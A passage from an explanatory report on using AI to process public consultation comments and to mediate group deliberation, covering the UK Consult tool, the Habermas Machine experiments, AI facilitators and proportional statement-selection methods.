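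None of these accounts shows whether editors now reach agreement sooner. Most governments also could not copy the rule. A Wikipedia editor can hide a comment because of how it was written, but an American agency has to answer a significant point whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Software that reads the comments

An agency that can't turn comments away can get a machine to sort them. The British government does this with a tool called Consult. It first reads all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns one or more of the themes to each response, and officials see the results on a dashboard where they can search the original text.

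The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Reading every response would have taken 2,500 hours at three minutes each. The team still read stakeholders' responses in detail themselves, so the saving came from the other responses.

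The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). For each response, reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and changed any they disagreed with. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partial matches. If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, the score is 0.8.

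| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but its test favours the tool because reviewers see Consult's themes before choosing their own. Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's themes for 20% of responses. Each reviewer then matches Consult on 80% of responses, but the reviewers match each other on at most 68%, made up of the 64% they both leave alone and the 4% they both change. Consult would have this advantage even if every change the reviewers made was right. A fairer test would have reviewers choose themes without seeing Consult's.

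The evaluation gives better evidence that Consult gets the overall pattern of responses right. Reviewers' changes moved the common themes up or down the rankings by only half a place on average. Consult also did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability. On responses from an organised campaign, Consult at first scored only 0.46 and 0.42 when compared with the two reviewers, but the reviewers scored only about 0.48 when compared with each other. In a second round, Consult scored 0.86 when compared with a single reviewer.

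The rankings don't show how well Consult handles rare points, because they left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as making a point that no theme on the list covered, an option Consult did not have. Such a system might put the tenant's message about the wiring under "cost of new heaters" or under no theme at all. In 2025 the science department, DSIT, planned to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Officials would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them, so they might notice the mistake, but a single misplaced message would be easy to miss.

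Consult is not yet in general use. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, as archived in September 2026, said the team couldn't take on new consultations and planned a wider launch in 2027. The Department for Transport has a similar tool and expects it to save up to £4 million a year, Highways Magazine reports.

### The duty to give reasons

American agencies are also starting to use AI to analyze public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral toward a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses one to detect sentiment and sort comments into categories, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

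Sorting comments into "for" and "against" treats them as votes. The person who noticed that a scooter rule also covered wheelchairs would be counted as one of 5,001 opponents. If the agency overlooked the point in its final rule, it would have failed to answer a significant comment, even though its software had processed every comment.

US law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with the help of AI. One difficulty is that usually no one can work out how an AI system reached its conclusion. This matters more when officials see only the software's summary of the comments than when they use it to find comments and then read them.

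In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry cites a legal group's claim that the Education Department appears to have used AI both to review comments and to answer them. The memo also quotes Tara Aida's argument that the law treats written text as a proxy for intellectual engagement. A detailed reply used to be evidence that an official had thought about the comment, just as a long letter was evidence that the writer cared. If agencies can generate replies as easily as campaigns generate letters, the replies stop being evidence too.

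### Machines at both ends

Suppose the tenant types twenty words about the wiring. A chatbot expands them into a 400-word letter, and the agency's software reduces the letter to one line in a summary. If each step preserves the detail about the wiring 90% of the time, the detail reaches an official 81% of the time, so the official would have been better off reading the original twenty words.

Machine reading helps more with mass campaigns. Software can group 20,000 differently worded letters as easily as an official recognises copies of a template, so rewording no longer multiplies the work. In the water review, sorting cost less than half a penny per response. If reading becomes that cheap, it will no longer limit how many comments an agency can take.

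But institutions still have to check arguments after sorting them. Consult can show that 3,000 people think the new heaters will overload old wiring, but somebody has to find out whether they are right.

Campaigns can also adapt to the software. The code for Consult is public, so outsiders can check it for faults, but a campaign could also run its letters through the code before sending them and revise them until its preferred argument appears as a separate theme. The campaign would then have helped shape the summary that the agency receives.

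### Counting arguments instead of letters

An agency can remove much of the incentive to send it 20,000 letters by ignoring how many arrive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out that American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The content of each distinct argument is what counts.

The Environmental Protection Agency already posts a representative letter for some mass comment campaigns instead of every submission. By October 2026 it had received 121,798 submissions on a rule about which waters federal law protects, but it had posted only 2,095. Much of the gap probably comes from 47 mass campaigns handled this way, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*.

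The raw totals have been unreliable in any case. Until September 2026, anybody who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. News reports cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received about 165,000. A maintenance order for a single model of aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. The government has since removed the question from the form but has not corrected the old totals.

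Better ways to handle large numbers of comments would be useful with or without AI. Regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open enough new proposals to explain this increase. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

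This approach disadvantages people who write mainly to show that they care, because their letter adds nothing once somebody else has made the same point. It also gives campaigns a reason to have a chatbot write 500 different objections instead of 20,000 versions of one, because only distinct arguments count and an official has to consider each of them. Officials can dismiss trivial objections briefly, but they have to read them first, and some objections will raise new dimensions like those that brought back the council's cycle.

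### Asking a panel of 100

If officials ignore the volume of messages, they have no measure of what the public wants. A randomly selected panel can provide one. Suppose that 30% of residents oppose a rule. The table compares a random panel of 100 residents with 20,000 messages from people who chose to write. The last column gives the range that would contain the results of 95% of such panels.

| Opponents' chance of writing, compared with supporters' | Opposed among 20,000 messages | Opposed on the panel |
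|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 21–39% |
| Twice as high | 46% | 21–39% |
| Ten times as high | 81% | 21–39% |

The panel's estimate is imprecise, but an estimate based on the messages can be off by 51 points, and another 20,000 messages would not reduce that error. A chatbot can make the bias in the messages worse by making it easier for one side to write, but it can't add anyone to the panel.

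The advantage depends on who accepts the invitation. If opponents are twice as likely as supporters to give up a weekend, the panel will on average be 46% opposed, the same share as in the messages in the second row. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying people, covering childcare and asking everyone's opinion before inviting them, as deliberative polls do. They should also keep the members' names private, because 100 people are a much easier target for tailored persuasion than 17 million.

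A panel doesn't necessarily save time. If each member spends 16 hours on the question, its members spend 1,600 hours in total, while reading the South Coast messages at three minutes each would take 1,000. A short survey would take far less time, but its respondents would have barely thought about the rule.

Everyone outside the panel loses their say. With 17 million residents and 100 seats, each resident has a one in 170,000 chance of being chosen, however much the rule affects them. A panel is also a poor way to find rare knowledge. If one resident in 10,000 knows that the wiring in old buildings cannot support an electric heater, the panel has only a 1% chance of including one of them. A random group of 20,000 residents would have an 86% chance of including one, and people who know about the problem are presumably more likely than others to write.

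An agency could therefore use the open consultation to find out what might be wrong with a rule and the panel to find out how much people care. The South Coast district could show a panel several versions of its rules, such as one with lower fees and one that gives old buildings more time, and ask members which ones they would accept. Somebody would still have to write versions that people on both sides might support.

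## Can an AI mediator help a divided group agree?

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a whole group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. A mediator mainly reduces the work of finding a proposal that enough people accept. An AI facilitator instead joins a live discussion to prompt, summarise or balance it, and mostly helps members use what they already know. Trials of both have had mixed results, largely because groups fail to agree for different reasons.

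### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question. The group's members never talk to each other, and each first writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model reads these opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group. A second, smaller model then uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner.

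Suppose Ruth, Sam and Uma now sit on a council with two more members, Vera and Will, and the five must decide whether to close the high street to cars. Each writes down an opinion. Ruth wants the street closed because of the fumes, and Vera wants it closed because children walk to school along it. Sam suggests closing it at weekends. Uma says the shops need customers who drive, and Will says his mother can't walk from the car park. The table shows the predicted rankings if the model drafts only three statements.

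| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Close it | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| Vera | Close it | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| Sam | Close it at weekends | Leave it open | Close it |
| Uma | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it |
| Will | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it |

Only Sam puts weekend closing first, so it would come last if the system counted first choices. But the system uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. The members prefer closing the street at weekends both to closing it completely and to leaving it open, by three to two in each case. A statement that beats every other one in these comparisons always wins. If the pairs form a cycle, as they did when the council voted on houses, the rule gives priority to the larger majorities. Near-copies don't split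 the vote, so the weekend statement would still win if the model had drafted ten versions of it.

The system repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members themselves then rank. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private. Uma objects that Saturday is the shops' best day, and Will objects that the statement ignores disabled people. The two models then draft and rank new statements, using both the critiques and the original opinions. The revised winner might propose closing the street on Sundays for six months, letting disabled people drive in, and counting shoppers before deciding about Saturdays. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. Sam, Uma and Will might prefer the revised version, while Ruth and Vera would rather have kept the Saturday closure.

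The simulated election seems to matter more than the quality of any single draft. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

### What the experiments found

The experiments date from 2023 and used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so they are a first result from an old system. The participants were 5,734 UK residents, most of them recruited through an online platform. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

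In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one person as the mediator, trained them to write group statements, and promised them a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement by the human mediator and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but their endorsements were still stronger once the researchers adjusted for length. The machine therefore had a modest advantage over amateurs, and it wrote its statements in seconds, while they took several minutes. A professional mediator, who would normally also talk to the parties, might have done better.

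The critiques helped too. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether members simply liked whatever they had worked on, the researchers asked 50 more groups to write critiques, then showed them statements generated with and without those critiques. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

To measure agreement, the researchers asked members for their position on each question before and after the session. They subtracted the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one and 100 if it is unanimous. The average score rose by about eight points. One member joining the larger side raises a group's score by 40, so the average increase is what we would see if that happened in one group out of five. In the first of three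 sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

In another 75 groups, the members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Their agreement scores did not change, so reading the opinions was apparently not enough. However, these members also wrote no critiques and never spoke to each other, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than a meeting. When human mediators wrote the winning statement, opinions converged by a similar amount, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than who drafts the text.

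The researchers also measured positions immediately after the session, so the shifts may have faded later, as most of the change did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants were not a representative sample of the public, so Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups, with the Habermas Machine as mediator. Agreement also rose within these groups. On five questions, there was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction, although they had deliberated separately.

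| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Opinions on Brexit, which most people had formed years earlier, did not change.

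Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the political left, so the AI might have pushed people that way. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the AI's statements leaned towards it. They found a slight tendency, which could be due to chance. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a small one.

The assembly also left out the stage at which members of a real citizens' assembly question experts. If the five councillors wrongly believed that closing the street would block ambulances, the Habermas Machine could include that mistake in a statement they all endorsed.

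### From the laboratory to real disputes

Organisations have begun to use AI in real disagreements. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that used AI to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It also cites We the People, an American national conversation run by the Napolitan Institute and Google's Jigsaw unit, and Columbia University's use of the tool Sway to calm tensions between students. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper adds early evidence that a tool similar to the Habermas Machine can improve Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X add corrections to each other's posts.

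These uses show that people will try such tools on difficult subjects, but peacebuilders and volunteers have already chosen to look for common ground. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, endorsing a statement had no real consequences for participants. The researchers consider it an open question whether people will take part in good faith when the outcome has real political stakes.

Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany. They were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without seeing any output, and might change their minds after reading a statement they liked. But if sceptics stay away, the AI will find common ground among a narrower group than the one that has to accept the result.

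### Getting members to share what they know

Groups often overlook facts that only one member knows, because they keep discussing what everybody has already heard. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI facilitator could help. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member saw six ratings of each candidate, four that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Each member's ratings favored a different candidate, so the group could find the best one only by combining their ratings. Everybody in the group earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

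The facilitator had not seen any of the ratings. After each new chat message, one AI model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the corresponding message. The facilitator wrote privately to each member in some groups and to the whole group in others.

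| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Average number of private facts shared about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both facilitators raised the success rate by 24 percentage points. Each condition had only 46 groups, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. In an earlier experiment that Córdova and colleagues cite, AI facilitation made groups share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

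Even the groups that shared the most left most of the private facts unmentioned. The groups with private messages did just as well, although their small increase in sharing could be due to chance. Córdova and colleagues suggest the private messages may have helped members accept facts that went against their first impression.

With the facilitator, members also sent about 60% more messages endorsing a choice. The odds of a unanimous vote rose at least fourfold, while the odds of a correct one rose 2.7-fold, so some of the extra unanimity may have been for the wrong candidate. A hiring committee that judged the tool by how often everyone agreed would overestimate how much it had helped.

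### When the group hardly disagrees

The hiring task had a correct answer, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help on a task without one. The experiments by Parisi and colleagues come closer to a question of values. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and each member then proposed a division. The researchers gave away $7,200 based on these proposals, giving more weight to groups whose members' proposals were closer together. Their larger study had 675 participants. Each group completed one round without AI, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that asked questions when the discussion drifted or the group agreed too quickly.

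Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. Groups had little room to improve, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion and everyone had a reason to agree. The result is therefore weak evidence about deeply divided groups.

Participants still preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and many said it had included everyone. But in the surveys after each round, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. They also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and participation was no more even. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion.

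The AI facilitators also influenced where the money went. When the AI asked questions, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less than in rounds without AI, and when it summarised, 3.8 points less. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so other experiments need to confirm it. A 5.5-point effect would move nearly £5,000 of a council's £90,000 budget. The transcripts suggest that nobody instructed the AI to favour any recipient. By repeating the divisions people had proposed, it sometimes made an unusual figure look like the obvious starting point. A human chair could easily have the same effect by reading one member's figure back to the room, but an AI could have it in thousands of meetings at once.

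### Speaking up for a junior colleague

A group member may have a useful fact or objection but keep quiet because that seems safer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues created this situation with 96 Korean participants in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). In each group of four, three participants played senior colleagues and one a junior. They had to choose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in another. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide on a bonus.

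Each group completed one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that anyone in the group disagreed. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

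| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the secret channel did the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had expected. The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors couldn't defend their opinion as they watched it fail, and some worried about who would be responsible if it succeeded.

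Counterarguments that came only from the AI did not put the junior in that position. One junior said these counterarguments made the atmosphere more fluid, and a senior welcomed the suggestion to consider another option. But across all conditions, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

The seniors discounted messages because of where they seemed to come from, much like the employers who could no longer tell which job pitches had taken effort. The seniors were wrong to do so, since some of the messages expressed what a colleague really thought. Hiding the junior's name protected the junior from retaliation, but it also kept the seniors from seeing that a colleague held the objection, which was the best reason to take it seriously.

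### Why the results differ

Across these trials, AI seems to help most when the group already has what it needs to agree but has not yet put it together. Nobody has tested this interpretation directly, and the trials used different people, AI models and measures.

Suppose all five councillors want what is best for trade on the high street. Uma knows the shops sell little on Sundays, Will knows the car park is half empty, and Sam knows takings rose in a nearby town after it closed its main street. As in the hiring task, the members want the same thing and each has part of the answer. They may only need a facilitator that gets them to discuss these facts.

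Now suppose the councillors have heard all the facts, but Ruth cares most about clean air and Uma about trade. More facts won't settle their disagreement. The table shows how many days of closure a week each councillor would accept.

| | Days of closure the councillor would accept |
|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 to 7 |
| Vera | 1 to 7 |
| Sam | 1 to 3 |
| Uma | 0 or 1 |
| Will | 0 or 1 |

Four of the five would accept one day, and no other number has as much support. A mediator that reads everyone's opinion could find this quickly, which would be useful to a council that decides by majority. If all five must agree, no number of days will work, because Ruth wants at least two and Uma and Will would accept at most one. Better drafting cannot change that, though it could produce a statement vague enough for all five to endorse, such as one calling for "a better balance between people and cars". They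 would then have the same argument when they had to choose the number of days.

The mediator could still look for something else to add to the deal. If free parking behind the shops persuaded Uma and Will to accept two days, all five could agree on a weekend closure. A second issue can split a majority, as Ruth's point about buses did, but it can also give people something to trade. Trading requires members to reveal what they would give up, and when everyone must agree, each member has a reason to hold out for more. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no such reason, because they gave up nothing by endorsing a statement.

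An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person found the conversation better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. Such a conversation may make it easier to live with a disagreement, or to start negotiating about it, without reducing it.

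The junior colleagues knew what they wanted to say, but the seniors controlled the decision and the bonus. An AI could add arguments, but the seniors could still ignore them. A secret ballot, or having someone independent decide the bonus, might have helped the juniors more.

### What the designers expect of mediation

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper treats the mediator's statements as proposals that people can criticise, change or reject. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the five councillors an agenda for their next meeting. It could also describe the dispute in terms that both sides recognise, and so help them reach the kind of meta-agreement that makes majority votes more consistent.

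The paper suggests starting with local bodies such as school boards and neighbourhood associations, where people regularly have to agree on a text. Human mediators could also use the machine for first drafts. It might help countries negotiate treaty wording, though the paper calls this more speculative and suggests leaving the most important details to existing methods.

Private mediation gives group members no chance to build trust, and better models will not change that. Members who never meet may write more honestly, because nobody will judge them. But Ruth may endorse a six-month trial and still suspect that Uma will find an excuse to end it after two months. If carrying out an agreement depends on the members' goodwill, a well-drafted statement may not be enough.

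The designers most hope to help much larger groups. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, look for agreement among groups of ten tables, then combine the ten results. In the experiments, opinions averaged 65 words, so reading all 1,000 would take more than four hours. A resident could read the ten opinions from one table in under three minutes and check whether the table's statement reflected them. If the machine instead drew a single statement from all 1,000 opinions, it might include views that nobody expressed, and hardly anyone would be able to tell.

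The plan was untested when the paper appeared, and the original experiments had at most five people per group. Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine designed to win endorsement from very large groups might write short, bland statements. For example, a thousand people can probably all endorse "a better balance between people and cars".

Even if the plan works, it won't save the residents much time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. At 15 minutes per question, 1,000 residents would spend 250 hours on just the first round of tables. That may be a good use of their time, but it limits how many questions a town can settle this way.

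### When members arrive with AI-written opinions

Participants in the original experiments had five minutes to write each opinion, before most people had much practice with chatbots. Council members today might have a chatbot write theirs. We can only infer the effects of this from how the AI mediator works.

The procedure handles volume well. Each member submits one opinion of at most 200 words, and each predicted ranking counts once, so a chatbot that can produce forty memos gives Uma no extra weight. The word limit also removes most of the advantage that AI persuaders got from making more claims than a person could.

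Generic opinions are a bigger problem. The second model uses only Will's text to predict what he would accept. If he asks a chatbot for a case against closing the street without mentioning his mother, it will probably write about trade and parking. The machine would then predict that he would accept the same things as Uma. It might offer free parking behind the shops, which would not help his mother because she cannot walk from there. Will could correct this in his critique, but only if he reads the statement and writes the critique himself.

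A chatbot that first asked Will why he objected might help him write a better opinion than he could alone. The 2026 paper suggests using AI as this kind of coach, partly so that people who write well don't have an advantage. It also warns that coaching could become manipulation. A coach that mainly agreed with its users and gave them one-sided facts could leave them further apart before the process begins, as Rathje and colleagues found with some chatbots on political issues.

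Members might also use a chatbot to mislead the mediator. Exaggeration would not help Uma, because her ranking of the three statements would stay the same if she wrote that closing the street would ruin every shop. But suppose she pretends to prefer full closure to weekend closing. Full closure would then beat weekend closing by three votes to two, weekend closing would still beat leaving the street open, and leaving it open would still beat full closure. If the system broke this three-way tie at random, Uma would have a one in three chance of her favourite outcome and the same chance of her least favourite. If she were honest, she would be certain to get weekend closing. The gamble makes sense only if she thinks weekend closing is nearly as bad as full closure, and she would have to keep up the pretence when the members rank the statements themselves.

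Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. A chatbot could speed up that learning. If Uma had access to a similar mediator, she could try out dozens of opinions at home and submit the one that produced the statement she liked best. If all five did this, the group's statement would be based on positions that none of them held.

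Some developers want AI to do more than mediate. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* argues that mediators only modestly widen participation, because people still have to show up, and that AI could stand in for those who don't. A representative could take part in a hundred consultations while the person it represents was at work, which would save that person the reading they would still have to do with a mediator.

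But mediation may depend on some of that time. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that too much automation could remove the friction that makes deliberation valuable. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the people whose positions moved closer together had each written an opinion, compared several statements and explained what was wrong with the winning one. If five representatives did all this for the councillors, they might produce the same plan to close the street on Sundays, but Ruth and Uma would have no reason to be any closer to agreement than before.

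## Is agreement on a machine-drafted text the group's own?

Even if the five councillors do the work themselves and all endorse the plan to close the high street on Sundays, an AI mediator wrote the text, and their agreement may be worth less than it appears. The text may leave out something one of them cares about, or be so vague that each of them reads it differently. They may also have endorsed it without finding out why the others did. A mediator makes an acceptable proposal easier to find, but people still have to check what they have accepted.

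### The weight of minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine's statements favoured the majority. They used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between the two sides of a question. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members. With the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 100, a statement that weighted every member equally would be at 29. The first statements were at 29, and the versions revised after members' critiques were at 36.

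The minority therefore got slightly more than its share of the text. But a position on a line shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement at 36 could still leave out that Will's mother can't walk from the car park. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the machine's statements presented the majority's position better than human mediators' did, but did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. As opinions changed, the majority also grew more often, in 29–32% of discussions, compared with 20–26% for the minority.

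A mediator can also get people's preferences wrong. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. These people's simulated votes would count as much as anyone's but could go to the wrong statements. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

Even a fair statement can mislead outsiders if it is presented as unanimous when some members disagreed. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine and warns that its consensus text could be misrepresented in this way. Publishing the vote beside the text would make this harder to do.

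### Five statements instead of one

A group can also protect minorities by publishing several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this. A language model proposes statements and predicts how highly each person would rate them. A selection rule uses the predictions to choose a list that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

With 100 people and five statements, the rule assigns 20 people to each statement. It guarantees that, whatever rating level is chosen, no group of 20 or more people would all rate their assigned statements below that level and the same alternative at or above it. This holds for any alternative anyone could write. With *n* people and *k* statements, this minimum group size is *n/k*.

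Suppose that 55 of 100 residents want to close the high street to cars, 25 want to leave it open and 20 want to close it at weekends. The model first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The rule assigns that statement to the 20 residents who like it most, sets them aside and repeats the search with the other 80.

| Round | Statement | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
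| 1 | Close it, because of the fumes | 20 of the 55 who want it closed |
| 2 | Close it, so that children can walk to school | 20 more of the 55 |
| 3 | Leave it open, because shops need customers who drive | 20 of the 25 who want it open |
| 4 | Close it at weekends | The 20 who want this |
| 5 | Whatever happens, disabled people must be able to reach the shops | The remaining 15 who want it closed and five who want it open |

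If the town had simply published the five most popular statements, all five could have called for closure, since 55 people would support each one. The people in the last row have little in common, so the best statement for all of them leaves out the main question. The guarantee allows this because neither the group of 15 nor the group of five is large enough to be guaranteed its own statement. Publishing ten statements would lower the threshold to ten people, but everyone would have more to read.

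To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5 out of 6. In the round when the rule sets aside the first of them, all 20 are still available, so the model could choose their statement. Any statement it chooses instead must also have 20 ratings of at least 5, including one from the person set aside. So at least one of the 20 ends up with a statement they rate at least 5.

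A list can also overstate how common a minority view is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one statement for each makes the views look equally common. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) divide up a total number of words instead of a number of statements, so the view held by nine people would get nine-tenths of the words.

A list shows what people think, but the town still has to decide about the street. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for a single text, based on an idea from social choice theory called the proportional veto core. Under this test, the 25 residents who want the street open could block a statement if more than three-quarters of the alternatives were ones they all preferred to it. A majority therefore can't impose a text that a quarter of the town ranks near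 the bottom. Chooi and colleagues have an efficient way to find statements that approximately pass, but they have tested it only on synthetic preferences.

### How accurate the model has to be

Fish and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and finds the best of all possible statements. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, the model correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time.

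Boehmer and colleagues worked out how such errors weaken the guarantee. If every prediction is within one point of the truth, a group of 20 can end up with statements that every member rates as much as two points below one they could have shared. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support the best one would get, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be guaranteed representation. GPT-4o's average error was almost one point, so some of its errors must have been larger, which would weaken the guarantee further. In simulations, however, the lists did much better than this worst case.

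In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used the method to produce five statements on abortion policy from the written answers of 100 US residents. Three statements were clearly for abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings. Only one chose a rating below "well".

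Much of this success did not depend on the selection rule. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three chose one below "well". The rule helped more in avoiding groups that were poorly served. A statement from GPT-4o's list would have served at most five people better than the rule's list did, while a statement from the rule's list would have served up to nine people better than GPT-4o's list did. Both groups were far smaller than the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, but the researchers compared each list with only five alternatives.

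For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting people vote on each other's statements as well as on the machine's. The group would adopt the machine's list only if no member's statement showed that the list broke the guarantee. In a group of 100, reading 100 statements of 60 words would take each person about 24 minutes, or 40 hours in total. The check is worth having, but it brings back much of the reading that the machine was supposed to save.

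### What summaries leave out

An ordinary AI summary has no such guarantee. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries by 18 models, using 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated an AI summary on several qualities, including how well it represented their opinion. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score the 18 models.

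To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' and by using software to find unusual answers. The table shows how much worse the summaries represented these opinions than the rest, with the differences converted to points on the five-point scale that people had used.

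| Minority opinions | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| The writer thought most people disagreed | Up to 0.64 | About 0.16 |
| Software found the answer unusual | About 0.24 | About 0.32 |

When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was less than 0.02 points, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the difference.

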